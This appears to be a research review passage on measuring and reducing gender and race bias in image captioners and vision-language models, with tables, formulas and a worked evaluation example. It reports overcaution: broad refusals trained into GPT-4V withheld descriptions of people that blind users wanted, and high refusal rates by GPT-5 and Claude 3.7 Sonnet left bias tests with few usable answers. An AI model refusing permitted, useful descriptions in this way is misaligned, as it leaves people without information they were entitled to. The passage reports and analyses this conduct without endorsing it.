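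In the paper's examples, fine-tuning and prompt tuning made all three answers, including "unsure", about equally likely. The team suggest this happened because they shuffled the order of the options, so the models learned to spread their probability over the letters A, B and C. A model that does this for every question will show little bias but fail most other tests, which could explain the prompt-tuning results. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models a new way of answering multiple-choice questions, which may not affect whether their captions call a man in scrubs a doctor.

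### A smaller gap is not always an improvement

A similar problem affects *Freeze and Reveal*, in which Kavuri and colleagues trained the vision side or the text side of a model separately. They trained on celebrity portraits with captions that refer to the person as "she" or "this gentleman", for example, and tested how well the model recognised gender in photographs of people at work. For pictures of one person, PaliGemma 2 gave these results:

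| Part trained | Women: right (%) | Men: right (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 46 | 33 |
| Text side | 99 | 98 | 1 |
| Vision side | 42 | 39 | 3 |

Training the vision side and training the text side both nearly closed the gap, but training the vision side did so by making the model worse than guessing for everyone. Training the text side made the model better at naming a visible person's gender, and this improvement carried over from portraits to workplaces. The test can't show whether the model's links between gender and occupations became weaker, or what the model would write about someone whose gender isn't visible.

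The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper gives two values for some of them. For pictures of two people, the gap after training PaliGemma 2's vision side is 0.18 in one place and 0.39 in another. Kavuri and colleagues also tried a less demanding method that automatically selects a third of the examples. It hardly helped CLIP on pictures of two people, where the gap was 0.30 before training and between 0.29 and 0.37 afterwards.

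### Training an editor

A developer can also leave the captioner alone and train a second model to correct its captions. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, built LIBRA, the editor that Lin and colleagues later tested on LLaVA. Its training data consists of human captions that the team deliberately made more stereotyped:

1. A classifier reads each COCO caption with the gender words hidden and guesses the person's gender. If it guesses wrong, the person doesn't fit the stereotype for that scene, and the software swaps the gender word. A caption about a woman on a skateboard might then say "man".
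2. A language model replaces some of the other words. The software keeps the new caption if it makes the person's gender easier to guess, for example because it now mentions a kitchen in a caption about a woman.
3. The editor gets the photograph and the altered caption, with a fifth of the words hidden so that it has to look at the picture, and learns to restore the original caption.

The team applied the finished editor to nine captioners. For six of them, the table gives the percentage of captions with the wrong gender, the LIC score (how much the rest of the caption reveals gender), and the CIDEr score (caption quality). The team had retrained the captioners, so the scores aren't comparable with earlier ones.

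| Captioner | Wrong gender: before | Wrong gender: after | LIC: before | LIC: after | CIDEr: before | CIDEr: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 23.6 | 5.7 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 58.3 | 72.0 |
| FC | 10.3 | 4.3 | 2.9 | −0.2 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| UpDn | 5.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 115.1 | 110.1 |
| ClipCap | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 | −1.5 | 103.7 | 100.6 |
| GRIT | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 123.3 | 116.8 |
| OSCAR | 3.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 119.8 | 113.1 |

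After editing, the error rate was between 3.9% and 5.7% in all nine cases, regardless of the captioner's original rate. The editor apparently replaces the captioner's prediction of gender with its own, which reduces errors if the captioner is weak but adds them if it is good. Recent VLMs make errors about 1% of the time or less on clear photographs, so an editor like this would probably make them less accurate.

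LIBRA did better on the rest of the caption, lowering LIC for all nine captioners. In OSCAR's captions, 91% of the uses of "little" with a gendered word were for women or girls, and LIBRA reduced this to 60%. Applied to the same captioner, Equalizer reduced gender errors but raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8, while LIBRA lowered LIC to 0.4 and left fewer gender errors than Equalizer did.

Training on deliberately stereotyped captions accounts for only part of this improvement. When Hirota and colleagues trained an editor on captions with random mistakes instead, it lowered UpDn's LIC from 4.7 to 2.2, while LIBRA lowered it to 1.5. The stereotyped examples mattered much more for OSCAR, whose LIC was 2.0 with the random version and 0.3 with LIBRA.

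The captioner never changes, so it keeps its associations, and they will affect any text that doesn't pass through the editor. The editor also has its own associations. It had learned to restore human captions, which often guess at gender, and in one example it changed "a man" to "a girl" for a skateboarder whose gender wasn't clear. The same fault appeared on a larger scale when Lin and colleagues applied LIBRA to LLaVA-NeXT.

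### Teaching neutral words and refusals

Training on gender-neutral captions can make a model use neutral words more often. In the experiment by Cabello and colleagues, one version of LXMERT filled the gaps in captions with words such as "person" about 20% of the time before this training and 37% afterwards. The trained model still used gendered words when they were likely to be right.

The evidence that neutral training changed the models' associations is much weaker. After further training to answer questions about pictures, exaggerated links between gender and other words became weaker in a neutral version of ALBEF but stronger in a neutral version of BLIP. In image search, queries about a "person" returned about twice as many pictures of men as of women, with or without the neutral training. Most of that difference came from the collection, which had about 1.7 pictures of men for each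 picture of a woman, so it is only weak evidence of a male default.

Even a model that writes neutrally can have unbalanced associations, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues found in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-VL.

Refusal is a more drastic way to keep a model from stating an association. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes how OpenAI prepared its first widely available GPT-4 model that accepts images. Early versions often produced stereotypes when testers made them choose between options and explain the choice. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, one early version focused on her body weight.

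OpenAI called answers like these ungrounded inferences, conclusions that neither the picture nor the request supports. It collected requests that had provoked them, such as a question about a pictured person's personality type, and trained the model to refuse. In the company's own test, the trained model refused all such requests. Half of the responses were as short as OpenAI wanted, up from 7.5%. OpenAI also intended the model to refuse most questions about sensitive traits, such as race and age.

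The refusal test measured whether the model would answer, not what associations it had. OpenAI had also found that the model recognised gender, race and age about equally well across groups, so at least some refusals withheld information the model could have given. Every request in the test was for an unsupported conclusion, but the model may also guess a person's job when a user asks only for a description, for example by writing "a nurse". A perfect refusal score therefore doesn't show how often ordinary descriptions contain such guesses.

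Refusing to describe people also withholds information from users who can't see the picture. Blind and low-vision people who tested Be My AI, an application built on GPT-4V, repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces of people they met, of people in social media posts, and of themselves. OpenAI planned to let the application describe people's features without identifying anyone by name. The same model could thus describe people more readily in one product than in another, with no change in its associations.

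The company described its broad refusals as a conservative first step and hoped to make them more selective. The figures are for a model from 2023, so they don't show what current systems refuse.

### Training for another purpose

Training that isn't aimed at bias can still change how a captioner describes people. Training for higher CIDEr scores made most of Tang and colleagues' captioners describe women as men more often. Training on ShareGPT4V's long captions made BLIP's choice of details more unequal.

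The researchers did not set out to teach the model anything about gender in either case. But captions score higher on CIDEr when they resemble human captions, and a guess that fits the scene often matches what a human wrote. Both changes appeared in ordinary descriptions of new photographs, where a reader would see them, though neither experiment examined the associations inside the model.

Later training may also undo an earlier bias correction. In the experiments with celebrity faces, a few thousand new examples overwrote an old bias, and they could presumably overwrite a correction too. Training on biographies nearly eliminated the effect of Steed and colleagues' edit to a text-only model. A shop that fine-tunes a debiased captioner on its old product descriptions might therefore reintroduce the stereotypes in those descriptions. It would need to repeat the bias tests on the finished model,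 because the original developer's results might no longer hold.

### Examples in the prompt

A few examples in the prompt can change a model's answers as much as fine-tuning does, without changing any weights. Xiang and colleagues found the largest effects when they tested whether a model continues a phrase such as "The doctor and" with "his" or "her". For pictures of two people, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples showing men, but for 9.7% after eight examples showing women.

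For pictures of one person, showing MiniCPM-o eight examples of women changed its 27.5-point gap against women to a 27.2-point gap against men. This did not change the model's weights or any associations stored in them. A large change in a model's answers after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that its associations have changed, since a new pattern of answering could also change the answers that much.

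The effect was much smaller in captions, where the models could use neutral words and the photographs were clear. The largest difference was in Phi-3.5-vision, which used the wrong gender for 2.3% of women after eight examples of men and 0.8% after eight examples of women. When the models answered general questions about pictures, the choice of examples made almost no difference to the gap between women and men. A test that uses only such questions could therefore miss an obvious change in pronouns.

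Balancing the examples in the prompt by gender reduced the gap in Phi-3.5-vision's error rates but did not remove it. The error rate was 1.9 points higher for women than for men after examples of men only, and 0.75 points higher after examples of four men and four women. Without any examples the gap was 0.09 points, but the model seldom named a gender and so had few chances to get one wrong.

Some systems automatically pick the examples that most resemble the new photograph. This gave Phi-3.5-vision a gap of about 2.3 points, roughly as large as with examples of men only. The gap arose because the collection had twice as many men as women and the software picked mostly men. Balancing the collection only partly solved the problem, since the most similar pictures could still be mostly of one gender. For three of the six models, putting equal numbers of women and men in the prompt worked better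 than choosing the most similar pictures, even from a balanced collection.

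## Measuring harm without relying on attribute labels

Most tests of bias in captions sort photographs by gender or race and compare the groups. A researcher can instead start with the ways a caption can harm people and ask what evidence would reveal each harm. The researcher can gather some of that evidence without labeling the people pictured, but some of it requires labels that only those people can supply.

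### Five kinds of harm

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies image tagging systems, which attach single words to pictures. It describes four ways that tags can harm a social group and one way they can harm individuals, by denying them the chance to say for themselves who they are. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang and colleagues) applies the same five types of harm to captions. The captions in this table are invented, though several adapt Katzman and colleagues' examples.

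| Harm | What the caption does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Denying self-identification | Puts someone in a category without asking them | "A woman at a desk", for a non-binary person |
| Reifying a group | Treats a social category as a natural fact that anyone can see | "A mixed-race man", judging only by his face |
| Stereotyping | Repeats an oversimplified belief that helps keep a group in a lower position | "A nurse with a patient", for a female doctor |
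| Erasing | Fails to recognise a group, or something important to it | "A candle holder on a table", for a menorah |
| Demeaning | Presents a group as deserving less respect | "A couple in costumes", for a religious wedding |

One caption can cause several of these harms at once. "A woman at a desk" also reifies gender, and if the captioner never uses a word for non-binary people, it erases them as a group.

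Reducing one harm can increase another. Katzman and colleagues point out that the obvious way to avoid reifying groups is to stop naming them, which conflicts with the obvious way to avoid erasing them, naming them correctly. A caption that describes a suffragist march as "people walking down a street" avoids reifying any group but leaves out what the march was about.

### Why each harm needs several measurements

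Katzman and colleagues sort the existing measurements into five families. A researcher can look for words a system should never use, compare how often it uses a word for different groups, compare its accuracy across groups, alter a picture and see what changes, or examine the system's internal vectors. All five can measure stereotyping. For example, a researcher could count the word "girly", compare how often men and women get job words, compare accuracy on "doctor", swap the person in a picture, or check whether the system looked at a truck when it wrongly wrote "man".

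Researchers can also use the same measure, how often captions apply a word to each group, to study different harms. A system that uses job words mostly for men is stereotyping, while one that uses "beautiful" mostly for white people is demeaning everyone else. A difference in frequency is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher says which harm it is supposed to show.

Wang and colleagues measured each harm in several ways on VinVL, then a leading captioner, using 17,360 pictures from COCO and 14,560 from Conceptual Captions. The table shows their four tests for demeaning captions on COCO. The first row has ranges because many words have several meanings. The lower figure counts a word only if all its meanings are on a list of demeaning terms, and the higher figure counts it if any of them is.

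| Test | VinVL | Human captions | Labels on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words on a list of demeaning terms | 0 (0 to 977) | 58 (13 to 2,492) | None |
| Prominent people left out, darker minus lighter skin (points) | 1.1 ± 1.6 | 0.03 ± 0.7 | Skin tone and outlines |
| Four known insults, such as calling a Black man a "boy" | 27 | 178 | Gender and skin tone |
| "Female" used as a noun for a woman | 0 | 33 | None |

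With only the word list, the team would have found nothing demeaning in VinVL's captions. "Boy" isn't on such a list because it is an ordinary word for a child, and no list can detect a caption that leaves somebody out. The human counts look much worse than VinVL's, but people wrote five captions for each picture and VinVL wrote one, so people had more chances to include a demeaning word.

### Matched images

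A researcher can compare the captions a model gives two pictures that differ only in the person shown. This reveals differences, such as "doctor" in one caption and "nurse" in the other, without a classifier guessing anyone's gender from the text or an annotator labeling a stranger.

Someone still has to decide what to vary, however, and that decision works as a label. An image generator prompted for "a Black woman" produces the appearance it has learned to associate with that phrase, and it may also change her age, expression or pose. A researcher could check for unintended changes by showing the pairs to people who don't know the intended difference and asking them to list every difference they see. Photographing two actors in the same clothes and room avoids using a generator, but the researcher still has to choose the actors.

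Sampling alone can also make captions differ, so the researcher needs to know how often two captions of the same photograph disagree about the person's job before attributing a difference to the person's appearance.

Some differences between captions are correct. Katzman and colleagues give the example of adding a cheongsam, a Chinese dress, to a picture. The caption ought to mention the dress, but calling it a "costume" would be demeaning. They also suggest adding an assistive device, such as a wheelchair, and checking that the system still reports a person. This would be a useful first test of how captions treat disability, which the large studies of matched images did not vary.

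### Asking for a story instead of a description

A model that calls everyone "a person" may still treat people differently when it does something else for them. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested this without asking about the person in the picture. They attached a photograph of a face with the note "I've attached my photo", so that it appeared to show the user, and then set one of three tasks:

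- **Story.** The model writes about an imaginary person and has to include details such as a job, an education and a personality. A text-only model then extracts these details. The team used 500 faces per group.
- **Explanation.** The model explains one of 120 college-level terms, such as "eigenvalue". The text-only model picks the most technical of the explanations written for different groups.
- **Exam.** The model answers multiple-choice questions in six college subjects, and the team compare its accuracy for each group of users.

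The photograph doesn't show what the user knows or likes, so a model that gives women simpler explanations than men must be inferring their knowledge from their appearance.

The team designed the test because newer models often refuse to judge strangers. On four earlier bias tests, GPT-5 gave unusable answers to between 49% and 97% of the prompts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to between 81% and 100%. The team counted "unsure" as a refusal, although it is the sensible answer to many of the older questions, so the high rates partly reflect appropriate caution. They still leave researchers with few answers to compare. Neither model refused any of the new tasks.

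The score is based on total variation distance, which measures how far a set of shares is from equal. If $P(a)$ is group $a$'s share of, say, all the stories about mechanics, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of groups, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{1 - 1/|\mathcal{A}|} \times \frac{1}{2} \sum_{a} \left| P(a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \right|$$

Suppose 75 of 100 stories about mechanics were for male users. Each group's share differs from one half by 0.25, so half the sum of the differences is 0.25. Dividing that by 0.5 gives 0.5, or a score of 50 on a 100-point scale. A score of 0 means equal shares, and 100 means that one group got every such story. The table shows six of the 20 models.

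| Model | Story: gender | Story: race | Explanation: gender | Explanation: race | Exam: gender | Exam: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B (open) | 48.0 | 26.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (open) | 35.1 | 23.9 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Gemma3-27B (open) | 21.6 | 23.7 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
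| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For stories, the 16 open models averaged 29.3 across gender and race, and the four proprietary models averaged 19.0. Most of that difference came from gender. The proprietary models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores may not apply to current models.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that all 20 models are biased, but the paper doesn't report what an unbiased model would score by chance. A job that appears in only one story automatically scores 100, and one that appears in ten would score about 25 for gender, on average, even if the photograph had no effect on the stories. The team average the scores over all the jobs, so unless they left out rare ones, part of every story score is noise, and a model whose stories include a wider range of jobs will look more biased. For the explanations, an unbiased model would score about 2 for gender by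 chance even if the team pooled all the comparisons in a subject, and 15 of the 20 models scored below 4.

The content of the stories is more convincing, because GPT-4o wrote about mechanics and software developers more often for men and about nurses more often for women, and noise would not follow stereotypes so closely. However, the prompt also asks for the character's gender. A model might give a female user a female character, which the team accept as harmless, and then choose "nurse" because of the character, not the photograph. The stereotype would still be real, but it could come entirely from the language model.

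This method needs labels for the faces but not for the scene, and it needs no list of gendered words. The team used the face labels from FairFace, which has two genders and seven races. The test can't replace a test of captions, because the model never describes anyone. Models' scores on the three tasks correlated only weakly with one another (between −0.11 and 0.21), so none of the tasks is likely to predict how a model describes people.

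### Checking each statement

A researcher can check whether the photograph supports each statement in an ordinary description. If the caption for the person in the apron is "A hard-working cook makes dinner for her family", the photograph partly supports "cook" and "makes dinner" but not "hard-working", "her" or "family". The researcher can judge this without knowing anything about the person's identity.

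One of Wang and colleagues' tests for stereotyping roughly amounts to checking captions for words that name something invisible, words that are more specific than the picture allows, and words for things that aren't there. In COCO, 65% of VinVL's captions had at least one such word. Of these cases, 23% involved something invisible, 9% an over-specific word and 68% something absent. The team call the 65% an upper bound because the software made many mistakes. For example, it treated "street" as an over-specific word for "road", and it relied on annotations that don't list everything in a picture.

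Many of these errors may have nothing to do with stereotypes, so the team set aside those whose word $c$ has only a weak link with any group $g$. They measured the link as

$$\max_{g} \left[ P(g, c) - P(g)\,P(c) \right]$$

If 25% of pictures show women, 4% have the word "handbag" and 2% have both, the result is 0.02 − 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. That is above the team's cut-off of 0.005, so they would keep a case where "handbag" was wrongly added. They then ranked the remaining cases by how often VinVL wrongly added each word, which put systematic errors ahead of one-offs. Calculating a word's link with a group requires group labels. Without them, a researcher can count unsupported statements but can't tell which group most of the errors affect.

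Claim checking also misses harm from true statements. "Overweight" may be accurate, and a caption can mention a man's tie but not a woman's without saying anything false. Wang and colleagues tested whether VinVL mentioned each of up to 500 kinds of object equally often for different groups, after allowing for the objects' size and position. VinVL mentioned ties less often for women and dresses less often for men. The differences were significant for 23 kinds of object by gender and 20 by skin tone. But 500 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 25 significant differences by chance, so specific examples such as ties and dresses are more persuasive than the totals.

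*Misfitting With AI*, a 2024 study of how blind people verify and contest AI errors, found that they experiment with the tool, compare devices, use their other senses and ask sighted people. These methods work for a food packet or a shirt, but they are much less useful for a stranger in an online photograph, because a blind reader can't touch the person and may not want to discuss them with anyone else.

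### What readers and pictured people want

The person a caption describes should have some say in whether it is demeaning, and the reader should have some say in whether it leaves out too much. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Bennett, Gleason and colleagues interviewed 25 people who belong to both groups and use screen readers, which read text aloud. Seventeen were Black, Indigenous or people of colour, 11 were transgender or non-binary, and three of them were in both categories. The team recruited them partly through activist groups, so their views may be stronger or better informed than those of most blind people.

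Nearly all participants wanted to know more about other people's appearance than descriptions usually offer, in at least some situations. Nineteen wanted this information when identity was the topic of conversation. One participant argued online with an activist who accused him of talking to her like a typical man talking to a woman. He hadn't known she was a woman. Others wanted to find people like themselves in a group, or to know whether a hair product was meant for hair like theirs.

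The participants rarely gave such details about themselves. Among those who regularly posted photographs, only three routinely mentioned their own race, gender and disabilities. The others didn't, mainly because their friends already knew. A researcher who studied only the captions blind people write would therefore underestimate what they want to read.

Nine of the 11 transgender or non-binary participants said that being misdescribed had affected them badly, compared with 4 of the 17 people of colour. These answers suggest that a measure of harm shouldn't treat every wrong word as equally serious, as an error rate does.

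*Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports that Be My AI mentioned people's gender, age, hair and ethnicity, with phrases such as "East Asian". Its blind users valued this detail, but three reported that it got genders wrong. One suggested saying "a woman with grey hair" instead of "an older woman".

What people need from a caption also depends on where the picture appears. Microsoft describes research by Stangl and colleagues in which blind and low-vision people wanted to know about the setting of a news photograph, but on a dating site might want to know a person's race, perceived gender and even attractiveness. The same caption could therefore be intrusive in one place and inadequate in another. One response is to let readers choose, and *Say It My Way* (2026) studied how blind users customise the answers these systems give, in a laboratory and in daily life.

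Some blind people now ask AI apps about their own looks. In *'AI mirrors' changing the way blind people see themselves* (2026), a BBC article that The Financial Express republished, a journalist who has always been blind describes photographing herself every morning so that an app can assess her skin. Vision Australia (2026) notes that these apps comment on make-up, clothes, hair and face shape, and that researchers are still studying their effect on body image. Most participants in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) did not use generative AI to ask about their looks. One participant wanted to know whether a tool would give the exact position of a stain or wrinkle, and how certain it was.

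These users have asked for a judgement of their appearance, so refusing to comment on it would not help them. But they can't check a word like "attractive" the way they can check the position of a stain, by touch or by asking a friend. Anyone evaluating these apps would need to ask users how the answers affected them over time, because even an accurate remark about someone's face could do harm.

### Should a caption name gender and race?

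*Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) compares Facebook's automatic alt text with the guidelines of two American museums. It distinguishes three possible problems with any word used to describe a person. The system may be inaccurate, the category may not be something a picture can show, and the detail may not matter in this picture to this reader. With a wheelchair, the first two are unlikely to be a problem because software can recognise one fairly reliably, but whether to mention it still depends on the picture.

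The argument for naming a person's apparent gender and race in a caption is equal access. Sighted people form an impression of both from a photograph, so a description that omits them gives blind readers less. One of Bennett and colleagues' participants preferred some information to none, even if some identities were wrong. The weakness is that a caption states an impression as fact. Another participant, who is neither a man nor a woman, had been described by the app Seeing AI as a 35-year-old woman and as a 50-year-old man.

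When the describer can't ask people how they identify, 24 of the 25 participants preferred descriptions of visible features, such as skin tone, hair and clothes, to identity labels. Readers can then draw their own conclusions, or none. But one participant asked what "medium skin tone" means to somebody who has never seen colour, and two thought a sighted describer who had made an assumption should share it. Hanley and colleagues add that someone still chooses which features to mention. If a caption says only "person" and "red nail polish", the reader may take the polish as a sign of gender. The features also aren't entirely neutral, since people notice skin tone partly because societies have used it to sort people into races.

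Bennett and colleagues' participants always preferred captions to use a person's own description of themselves where it was available, and only this approach can reliably avoid misgendering. A social network could take pronouns from a profile, for instance. But most photographs come with no such information, and someone who has told only close friends that they are transgender may not want a caption to reveal it to everyone else. Facial recognition could match more photographs to profiles, but Hanley and colleagues warn that people might then feel pressure to accept it to avoid a bad description.

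One approach is to leave personal attributes out of captions. Facebook's first system started with 200 common concepts and removed 103, including all words for gender. This avoids misgendering and unwanted exposure, but it can also leave out most of a picture's meaning. The system described a photograph of President Kennedy's car, taken moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car". Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants thought that people assume a person is white, cisgender and not disabled unless told otherwise. If so, leaving these details out doesn't give readers a neutral picture.

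A higher confidence threshold addresses only how accurately a classifier predicts the labels annotators would choose, and those labels can be wrong. Facebook required about 80% confidence for most tags and up to 98% for sensitive ones, but a person labeled a woman with 98% confidence may still not be one.

The participants disagreed about whether AI should describe race, gender and disability. Six wanted developers to release such features, nine wanted them to fix the problems first, and ten doubted that AI should do this at all. Averaging their answers would hide this disagreement. They agreed much more about control. Twenty-four said people should be able to decide how AI describes them and whether it analyses them at all.

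### A worked evaluation

Suppose a hospital wants captions for 200 staff photographs on its website. All the staff have agreed to take part, and they can say how they want to be described if they wish. To onlookers, 100 of them look like women and 100 like men. The team decide in advance what will count as harm:

| Question | Evidence of harm | Labels still required |
|---|---|---|
| Does the picture support each statement? | Unsupported claims about job, character or feelings | A checker's verdict on each statement, none on the person |
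| Who gets the unsupported claims? | A gap between groups that chance is unlikely to explain | Perceived gender, and perceived race for a similar test |
| Does the wording depend on who is pictured? | Different jobs for two actors in the same clothes and room | The difference that the team chose between the actors |
| Does the caption misname or demean someone? | An objection from that person | Self-descriptions, given voluntarily |
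| What does a reader come to believe? | A false or unsupported belief, or a missing detail that the reader needs | Readers' answers, and the facts to compare them with |

In this invented example, checkers find an unsupported claim in the captions of 45 of 100 women and 25 of 100 men, a gap of 20 percentage points with a margin of error of about 13. Many of these captions call a doctor in scrubs "a nurse". If the number were 45 for both groups, there would be no gap, but 90 captions would still mislead readers.

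The team then photograph each of 50 scenes twice, once with a man and once with a woman, keeping the scene identical. The captions give the two people different jobs in 15 scenes, and the man gets the higher-status job in 12 of these. When the team caption the same photograph twice, the job changes in only 4 of 50 cases. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, though the actors may differ in more than gender.

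Next, the staff read their own captions. Twelve of the 200 (6%) object to the gender word. But 8 of those 12 are among the 20 who told the team they are transgender or non-binary, so the rate is 40% for that group and about 2% for everyone else. Twenty people are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large enough to act on, and labels based on appearance would not have revealed it.

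Finally, the team replace every gender word with "person" and give the new captions to 40 blind readers. The objections about gender stop. But 30 of the readers now picture a man when they read "a person in a white coat", and several say they can't tell which colleague a caption describes. The team could restore gender words for the staff who asked for them, which would help with both problems. The doctors whose captions call them nurses would need a separate fix, because changing "a woman" to "a person" doesn't correct the job.
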